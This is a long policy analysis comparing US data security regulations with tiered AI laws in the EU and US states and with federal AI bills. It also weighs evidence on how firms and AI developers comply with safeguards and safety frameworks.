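Since 2016, New York, the Federal Trade Commission and the US health department have each written or rewritten a data security rule, moving towards named safeguards and deadlines. US agencies publish their reasons for changing a rule and their answers to public comments, which show what regulators thought was going wrong. These records cannot show that the new rules work better, and regulators see far more of the firms that fail than of the firms that choose their safeguards well.

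### New York's first compromise

The New York Department of Financial Services surveyed nearly 200 of the institutions it regulates before writing Part 500, its cybersecurity regulation. It proposed the regulation in September 2016 and received over 150 comments, many of them asking for more flexibility. It replied in its *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR*, published with a revised draft that December. The new draft tied the sections on encryption, multi-factor authentication, penetration testing and access privileges to each firm's risk assessment. The final version of February 2017 made few further substantive changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Cybersecurity Regulations* (2017).

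The department kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which it called essential to protect the markets, but narrowed the kinds of incident that firms had to report. It also kept the yearly certificate of compliance and refused to let firms follow their own controls or another published standard instead of the regulation. It warned that the risk assessment was not meant to permit "a cost-benefit analysis of acceptable losses". The HIPAA Security Rule, by contrast, lets the hypothetical clinic weigh costs against benefits to some extent.

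The compromise also produced New York's odd small-firm exemption. The first draft would have exempted firms that were small on several measures at once, including number of customers. The revision dropped the customer count, which was the measure most closely tied to the harm a breach can do. It also added a headcount test, and a firm now needs to pass only one of the tests to be exempt.

### The FTC follows New York, and two commissioners object

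The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began reviewing its Safeguards Rule in 2016, and most of the 28 commenters agreed that the rule was still needed. In April 2019 it proposed amendments modelled on Part 500. It received 49 comments on the proposal and, in July 2020, held a workshop with about 20 security experts. Industry groups opposed most or all of the changes, while consumer groups, academics and security experts generally supported them.

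The final amendments of 2021 named safeguards such as encryption, multi-factor authentication and an inventory of data and systems. They also prescribed what a risk assessment must contain. The FTC required regular reports to the board because it thought better-informed senior managers would be more likely to fund security. The security officers in Thaw's study had complained that a duty to be "reasonable" gave them no help with their budgets, so the reports addressed a weakness in the earlier approach. Each firm still designs its own program to suit its circumstances.

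The FTC also had to decide how tightly to define the safeguards it named. Car dealers wanted "encryption" to include any method that makes data unreadable, while researchers at Princeton wanted the definition to require current cryptographic standards. The FTC sided with the researchers, because a looser definition would have let a firm claim to comply after scrambling its data in a way that common software could reverse. Thaw had found that loophole in state breach notification laws. But the FTC did not prescribe a particular technology, so firms can change their methods as standards improve.

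Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson dissented, arguing that the FTC lacked evidence for fixed requirements and that these would encourage box-ticking and burden small firms. Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter answered that breaches showed the old rule was failing and that firms would keep their flexibility.

The dissenters were largely right about the evidence. Part 500 was only two years old when the FTC proposed to follow it, and Grindal's tentative finding that breaches fell afterwards did not appear until 2021. Breaches alone don't show that a rule is badly designed, since a firm may have broken the rule or, like Equifax, its own policy. The Equifax case does support one amendment, the inventory requirement, because the company lacked an accurate inventory.

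The dissenters' warning about box-ticking is less convincing as a defence of the old rule. OCR's auditors found copied templates and irrelevant documents under a flexible duty, so leaving the choice to firms had not prevented empty paperwork. A regulator can also test whether a login requires a second proof of identity, but it can judge a risk analysis only if it understands the firm's systems. The dissenters' argument about money is stronger, because a list that steers a limited budget towards the listed items may weaken other defences, as Thaw's officers said had happened with encryption.

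The FTC's concession to small firms only partly addressed the concern about cost. It spares them mainly paperwork, and they still have to pay for encryption and multi-factor authentication. This is defensible if those two safeguards prevent more breaches than the paperwork would, which the Israeli survey suggests but doesn't prove.

### New York revises its own rule

New York's second amendment is better evidence of what a regulator learned, because the department had spent five years examining firms under the first version. In *NY DFS Superintendent Adrienne A. Harris Announces Updated Cybersecurity Regulation* (2022), it described its approach as "data-driven" and said it was strengthening its risk-based method. But its examination reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the data support the changes.

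Several of the published penalties involved missing multi-factor authentication, which gives some idea of why the department moved towards fixed requirements. The 2017 regulation had required it mainly for people connecting from outside the firm's network. The 2023 amendments extended it to anyone using any of the firm's information systems, though a security chief can still approve an equivalent. In 2016 the department had conceded a link between encryption and the risk assessment. The amendments removed that link, and firms outside the small-firm exemption must now have a written policy that requires encryption.

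The amendments also require firms to report an incident within 72 hours, even if it happened at an affiliate or an outside service provider, and an extortion payment within 24 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Actual and Possible Impact* (2023). In *NYDFS Finalizes Updates to Part 500 Cybersecurity Regulation*, Paul, Weiss expected that firms would have to invest more in security as a result.

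The department rejected most of the comments on its first draft, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Updated Proposed Second Amendment to New York's Department of Financial Services* (2023). But it narrowed the definition of the largest companies, which face the strictest duties. The draft (NYDFS, 2022) counted the staff and revenue of all of a company's affiliates, while the final version leaves out affiliates with separate systems and security. The department also raised the headcount limit for the small-firm exemption from 10 to 20. The regulation therefore became stricter for most firms, with sharper differences between tiers.

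Bank regulators, by contrast, still leave most of the choice to each bank. Their examiners can challenge a poor choice in person during regular examinations. The FTC and OCR do not conduct regular examinations, so they have a greater need for rules they can enforce without knowing a firm well. New York fits this explanation less well, because it examines its firms and tightened its rule anyway.

### The health department turns against "addressable"

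The health department, HHS, defended flexibility longer than the others. When it first proposed security standards in 1998, commenters overwhelmingly agreed that health organisations differed too much for one set of solutions. They also warned that specific requirements would soon be obsolete. HHS therefore wrote general standards in 2003 and added the addressable category for extra flexibility. In 2013 a commenter asked it to drop the category as ambiguous, and it refused. It reversed its position in a proposal published on 6 January 2025, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*.

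HHS's proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule would make every implementation specification mandatory, with limited exceptions. The table compares some current duties with those in the proposal and in HHS's summary, *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Addressable | Compulsory for stored data and data in transit, with exceptions |
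| Logging in | Verify identity by any suitable method | Multi-factor authentication, with exceptions |
| Inventory | Not mentioned | Written list of technology and a map of where health data moves, updated at least yearly |
| Risk analysis | Compulsory; update as needed | Compulsory, with prescribed contents; review at least yearly |
| Recovery | Procedures to restore lost data, with no time limit | Written procedures to restore certain systems and data within 72 hours |
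| Testing | Periodic evaluation | Vulnerability scans every six months; penetration test and compliance audit every year |

Organisations could no longer use the current rule's four factors, which include cost, to decide whether to adopt a listed safeguard. They would still weigh those factors when choosing a product or method, and would also have to consider how well it would help them keep operating during an attack. A rural practice, for example, could meet some of the duties by moving its records to an online provider or hiring outside technical support.

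The exceptions to encryption cover four situations:

- equipment that cannot support current encryption, if the organisation has a written plan to move the data elsewhere and carries it out;
- patients who ask to receive their own records unencrypted, after the organisation has warned them of the risks;
- emergencies that make encryption infeasible;
- medical devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on conditions that depend on the device's age and whether its maker still supports it.

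The clinic with the ultrasound scanner would notice little difference. It would have to encrypt its other three laptops, as it already planned to, but would no longer need to argue about whether encryption was reasonable. It could leave the scanner's laptop unencrypted if the scanner is an older FDA-authorised device and the clinic has installed the manufacturer's updates. A locked room could still be part of the substitute for encryption, but the clinic's security official would have to approve the arrangement and review it at least once a year.

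### Evidence of a bad rule, or of firms that ignored it

HHS cited the 2016–2017 audits, the rise in breaches, recent settlements and the advice of the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, its advisory body on HIPAA. In one case settled in 2023, intruders had been in a firm's network for 20 months before ransomware revealed their presence. HHS also cited a 2021 survey in which only half of health care security professionals reported encrypting data in transit across their whole organisation.

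Much of this evidence concerns duties that were never addressable, including risk analysis and risk management, the two security duties in the audits, which had been compulsory since the rule began. HHS also said that many of the breaches OCR investigated might not have happened, or would have done less damage, if the firms had fully complied with the existing rule. That supports more inspection and enforcement at least as strongly as new wording. If most firms neglect a compulsory risk analysis, making encryption compulsory won't by itself lead them to encrypt.

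HHS had better evidence for some of the specific changes. In 2003 it chose not to require an inventory because it assumed that anyone analysing risks would make one. After nearly 20 years of enforcement, it found that firms routinely skipped the inventory and often did not know where all their health data was. An explicit requirement gives a clinic a concrete first task and gives OCR something simple to ask for.

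HHS also believed, from OCR's investigations and its contact with firms, that many treated "addressable" as "optional". The advisory committee shared this concern but recommended a milder change. Firms would have to adopt either the safeguard or a documented, reasonable alternative, and could no longer do neither. HHS went further and would allow alternatives only under the listed exceptions.

The M.D. Anderson decision, which overturned a penalty over unencrypted devices, was another reason. HHS disagreed with the court but also proposed new wording that would require working technical controls for all electronic health information. The case is probably the strongest argument in the record for a fixed requirement, because under one, OCR could base a penalty on an unprotected laptop without arguing about how much encryption is enough.

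### What the proposal would cost

HHS estimated that the proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or an average of $6.8 billion a year after discounting. If the 1.8 million organisations under HIPAA split that average equally, each would pay about $3,700 a year. Actual shares would vary widely, and employers that sponsor health plans would pay part of the total. But $3,700 is several times the $550 a year that the hypothetical clinic expects to pay in penalties, so many small practices would save money by ignoring the rule unless OCR inspected more of them.

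The estimate leaves out some large costs. HHS counted multi-factor authentication, penetration tests and yearly audits, but not inventories or wider encryption, which it regarded as already expected under the current rule. A firm that has done neither would pay more than the estimate.

HHS calculated that the proposal would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%, but it did not forecast how many breaches the proposal would prevent. Its figures imply that a breach costs about $500 for each person affected, so to break even the proposal would have to spare about 13.6 million people a year, a tenth of the number affected in 2025.

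The result depends heavily on that $500. HHS also cited a study that estimated the average breach costs a health care organisation almost $10.1 million. At that average, the 772 large breaches of 2025 cost about $7.8 billion, and the proposal would have to prevent almost nine in ten to break even. The $10.1 million method probably understates the benefit, because it leaves out patients' losses and may miss the cost of the rare enormous breach. The $500 method probably overstates it, because the cost per person tends to be much lower when a breach affects millions. The proposal could be worth its cost, but HHS's range of 7% to 16% looks more certain than it is.

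### The industry's objections and the delay

HHS did not offer small providers a general exemption like those from New York and the FTC. It argued that criminals see small practices as easy targets and that a cyberattack on a rural hospital can harm a whole community. One hospital in rural Illinois announced its closure in 2023, partly because a cyberattack two years earlier had stopped it from billing insurers for months. This example can also support an exemption, since a hospital that close to failure may not be able to pay for new safeguards.

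The previous administration published its proposal to strengthen the HIPAA Security Rule two weeks before leaving office, and HHS had received nearly 5,000 comments by March 2025. Many commenters supported stronger security requirements, but others objected to the cost, doubted that the duties were practical and worried about small and rural providers, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026). In December 2025, more than 100 health care organisations, led by CHIME, an association of health care technology executives, asked the health secretary to withdraw the proposal. They called it burdensome and inconsistent with the new administration's policy of reducing regulation, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026).

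The new rule is still a proposal, though many web pages describe it as final. HHS had planned to finish it in May 2026. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the government's 2026 regulatory agenda gives July 2027 instead and lists the proposal as a "long-term action". HHS has not explained the delay, and the new date is not binding.

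Lawyers who follow the proposal expect the final rule to be narrower. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts that the agency thinks would reduce risk the most. Troutman Pepper Locke, another firm, thinks a substantially revised rule is the most likely outcome and abandonment is unlikely. If HHS finishes the rule in July 2027 and keeps the proposed timetable, most of the new duties will apply about 240 days later, around March 2028.

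## Tiered obligations in AI law

While US agencies were adding named safeguards to their data security rules, lawmakers in Europe and several US states were writing their first broad AI laws. These laws tailor duties to firms in the same three ways, by open standard, default and threshold, but rely much more on thresholds than HIPAA or the bank guidelines do. All of them apply to developers, the firms that build an AI model or system. Some also apply to deployers, the firms that use one on other people, such as a bank that scores loan applicants with software it bought.

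### The EU AI Act sorts systems by their use

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices and regulates most other AI systems according to their use. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI in listed fields such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and policing. The Act mainly requires disclosure for chatbots and image generators, and it requires hardly anything for most other software.

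A system in a listed field is high-risk by default, but its developer may conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only spots duplicate job applications. The developer must document that assessment before selling the system and give it to the authorities if they ask. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption. The exemption resembles HIPAA's addressable specifications, but it covers nearly all the high-risk duties, whereas a clinic's written reason under HIPAA excuses it from a single safeguard.

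All developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. However, each developer judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers also need a quality management system that covers 13 listed subjects, in proportion to the size of their organisation but with the rigour and protection needed to comply with the Act. A five-person company can therefore have shorter procedures, but its product must be just as safe. A small clinic under HIPAA, by contrast, can cite its size and the cost as reasons for a weaker measure.

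Small firms get some further relief. Firms with fewer than ten staff may follow a simplified version of parts of the quality system, and small and medium-sized firms may use a shorter form for technical documents. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small developer with €10 million in turnover therefore risks at most €300,000 instead of €15 million.

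Developers certify their own systems for most of the listed uses. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside approval. National authorities can investigate any high-risk system on the market.

Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act applies these duties regardless of headcount, so they cover a staffing agency with 15 employees that screens CVs with AI. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using the system.

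Hardly any of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that would explain how to comply were not ready. This is a common problem with open-ended legal standards: firms required to reach "appropriate" accuracy had little guidance until someone defined the term. The Commission's proposal also extended several small-firm concessions to companies with up to about 750 staff.

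### General-purpose models: a compute threshold with exceptions

The EU Act has separate tiers for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Since August 2025 their developers have had to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model belongs to the upper tier.

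The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes once a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the model. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can avoid the upper tier if it shows that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also move a model that falls below the threshold into the upper tier because of its capabilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold. This makes the EU threshold more of a starting point than the revenue and headcount limits in New York's Part 500, which a firm either meets or does not.

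Developers in the upper tier must test their models (including with simulated attacks), secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in what these duties involve. It is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show compliance, and one that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory in the upper tier must assess:

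- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The signatory then defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and sends its written framework to the AI Office. Deadlines for reporting incidents are fixed and range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

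### California and New York: publish a plan and follow it

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers of the most advanced models should be required to write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the leading American example. It covers developers that have trained a "frontier" model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A cluster of 30,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would take about 96 days to pass that threshold and less than ten days to pass the EU's.

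SB 53 also has a revenue threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must notify the state of critical safety incidents. The notification deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Large developers must also publish a framework that covers required topics, including how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft.

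SB 53 fixes the topics a developer's framework must cover, but the developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and what to do when it finds them. Once it has published the framework, it must comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Under such a rule, Equifax would clearly have been in breach when it missed its own 48-hour deadline, and experts would not have needed to debate what was reasonable. But a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for the framework.

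The law's outside checks are weak. According to the committee's analysis, the bill's author dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns. The remaining checks are publication, incident reports and protection for employees who report dangers. The main penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties under the law but face no comparable fine for ignoring them.

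Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that the law's thresholds create a regulatory cliff, which could lead companies to stay just below them. This seems unlikely to matter much at the revenue threshold, because a company with $490 million in sales would be very unlikely to turn customers away to avoid publishing a framework whose content it largely decides. The concern would be stronger if the upper tier included audits or binding safety standards.

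New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments followed in March 2026. It now uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and also requires large developers to publish a framework. It differs in three ways:

- developers must report an incident within 72 hours, not 15 days;
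- the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones;
- a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that enforces Part 500, oversees developers.

The third difference may be the most important, because New York's financial firms are used to an agency that knows who they are and checks on them. Older descriptions of RAISE that mention a training-cost threshold refer to the text before the amendments.

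Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, all three states use revenue only to define large developers, so a company with no sales can still be a frontier developer.

### Colorado gives up the risk program

Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 was the American AI law most similar to the Safeguards Rule. It required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management program that was reasonable given the deployer's size and complexity, the nature and scope of its systems, and the sensitivity and volume of the data. It also required yearly impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the program and the assessments if they had not trained the system on their own data.

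Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new statute, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* confirms that the new statute drops the duty of care and the impact assessments.

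The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement* describes what a deployer must do:

1. It tells people beforehand that it will use such a tool to make a decision about them, and how to find out more.
2. If the decision goes against someone, it explains the decision and how to request details of the tool and the data behind it.
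3. If the person asks, it gives them a meaningful review by a human.

Colorado's AI law mainly requires developers to document their tools. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and the attorney general must also write detailed rules. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that liability now depends on each party's share of the fault, and that a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. If a landlord screens tenants with a tool that its developer sold only for sorting CVs, the developer would not share the landlord's liability.

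Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people see and dispute their credit files. Colorado has moved from management-based regulation to fixed duties at the point of decision. One advantage is that a rejected applicant can notice a missing explanation, whereas nobody outside the firm would have noticed a missing impact assessment. But the assessments were meant to reveal whether a tool rejects one group more often than another, which applicants can't tell from their own cases.

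### Safe harbours for following NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. Colorado's original 2024 law gave a defence to a firm that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the framework or an equivalent. That defence ended with the rest of the law, although Goodwin expects businesses to keep using such frameworks as evidence of reasonable care.

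Texas still has a safe harbour in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The act forbids firms to develop or deploy AI with the intent to, for example, discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm. A firm is not liable if it discovers the violation through its own review process and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the attorney general can sue, after giving the firm 60 days to fix the problem, and the penalty can reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be fixed.

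The Texas defence for firms that follow NIST probably matters less than it appears to. The main prohibitions depend on intent, and a firm that means to discriminate is unlikely to run a careful NIST program, so the firms that can use the defence are the ones least likely to need it. California requires large developers to describe how their frameworks use national and international standards, but following NIST is not a defence there.

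### The enacted laws side by side

| Law | What sets the tier | Fixed for everyone in it | Left to the firm | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use | Documents, logs, human oversight, quality system | Choice of measures; what risk is acceptable | Mostly the developer; national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision | Testing, incident reports, security | Risk levels and safeguards | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
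| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, then $500 million revenue | Published framework; incident reports | Content of the framework | Attorney general, with no audits | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, with a 72-hour deadline | Content of the framework | Office in the financial regulator; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Use in consequential decisions | Notice, explanation, human review | Internal governance | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation |
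| Texas AI governance act | Intended purpose | Prohibitions | Internal governance | Attorney general | $200,000 per violation |

California and New York place their main duties on developers, Colorado places its main duties mostly on deployers, and the EU and Texas regulate both. The American laws have made almost no use of headcount since Colorado repealed its headcount-based exemption. The EU Act still centres on an open-ended standard, and so, in effect, do the California and New York frameworks, because their thresholds determine who must write a plan but not how good the plan has to be.

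### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The current bills grew partly out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have overridden several state laws, including the three frontier laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then turned its frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

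The July text has the most elaborate tiers of any AI law or bill described here. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out, and each tier keeps the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over 36 months | Published framework; yearly independent audit; registration |
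| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, over 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer still writes its own framework, but a new official in the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for it. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, counts this use of developers' own frameworks, judged by licensed verifiers, among the bill's strengths.

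The verifiers would judge a firm's precautions adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The summary doesn't limit those benefits to the public's, so a verifier could count the developer's profits against risks that fall on everyone else. That would repeat the problem of the clinic that counted only its own losses. Each developer would also hire its own verifier, although the government would license the verifiers and Congress's auditors would report every year on their independence.

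The penalties are much heavier than California's. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Over a year that is $365 million, or about 7% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, while California's $1 million per violation is 0.02%. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

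Congress has since received two more ambitious proposals, and Trahan has revised her own bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared all three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
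| Binding safety standards | None | Approval required before release | Yes, set by the government |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, so the change in the last row is large. It may also have lost the bill some support, since Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised version.

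Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The administration is also acting without Congress, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

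The SAFE AI Act would leave firms the least choice. Developers would have to meet the government's standards and would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes civil penalties and emergency powers. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures after 18 months.

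SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though it is still a discussion draft and has one Republican sponsor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A laboratory with no customers

Suppose an AI laboratory has raised several billion dollars from investors and spent $3 billion over three years. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which it uses only for its own research, and it has no revenue.

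Under SB 53 this laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a framework, or a public report until it releases a model. The July FRONTIER text would also put it in the bottom tier, with no audit, because it lacks the $50 million in revenue needed for the large tier, though it has spent three times the required $1 billion. It would still be subject to an emergency order, which can cover development and internal use. The Great American AI Act would have excluded it, since that draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. The EU's duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, so they would probably not apply either.

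Revenue is a reasonable measure of what a firm can afford but a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. This laboratory could easily afford an audit, and a threshold based on spending alone would cover it. The SAFE AI Act comes closer than the others by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally, although whether the laboratory had to comply would depend on how the final bill defines a frontier developer.

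Compute is a better stand-in for danger, but it could become less reliable as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The EU can respond by lowering its threshold or designating an individual model. The July FRONTIER text lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with just 5 × 10^25 operations.

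## How far the health and finance findings apply to AI

How clinics and lenders behaved is only a rough guide to how AI companies will behave under similar laws, but some direct evidence already exists. New York City has regulated employers' hiring software since 2023, and about a dozen AI developers have designed their own safety plans. Regulators in Europe and California began using their powers against developers in August 2026.

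### Employers that judged whether the law covered them

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs or promotions. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. These requirements are fixed, but the employer first decides whether they apply. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

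*Null Compliance* (2024) reports how employers responded in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

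That 5% is not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 267 used a tool that the law covers. The compliance rate would be about 18% if 80 did and 70% if only 20 did. The researchers call this "null compliance": an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. OCR's auditors had an easier task, since HIPAA plainly covered the clinics they chose and a missing risk analysis was a violation.

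The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. But the published audits look suspiciously good. They report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects different groups. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

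Such a client may have good reason to stay silent. If the city counts one violation a day, the maximum penalty of $1,500 adds up to $547,500 a year, but publishing a bad ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination suit. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a bad result could keep using the tool without violating that law. The employer's legal risk comes mostly from publishing the result, just as planning was risky for the firm in Coglianese and Lazer's model.

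The city was unlikely to catch these employers. The state comptroller audited enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department in charge had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the staff called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including one to ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

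These results suggest that fixed requirements also fail when the regulated firm controls who is covered and the regulator doesn't check. Colorado's and the EU's AI laws let the firm make a similar first judgement about coverage. The EU's law is safer because the developer must put its reasons in writing, so a regulator can penalise a missing explanation without first proving that the system was high-risk.

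### What developers promised, and what they did

Developers of the most advanced models are much better than clinics at producing the document. At least 12 companies had published or announced a safety framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). California's SB 53 did not make frameworks compulsory until January 2026.

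The quality of AI companies' safety frameworks is harder to judge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against practices drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. They found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or check later whether it had kept them.

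Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a young field. A company can also be more or less careful in practice than on paper, and there is little evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. One study found that companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have seldom assessed compliance with the frameworks and that no standard external audit exists.

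Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance fits public documents with vague promises better than it fits the clinics' missing risk analyses. But a company may also be vague in good faith because it does not yet know what it will find.

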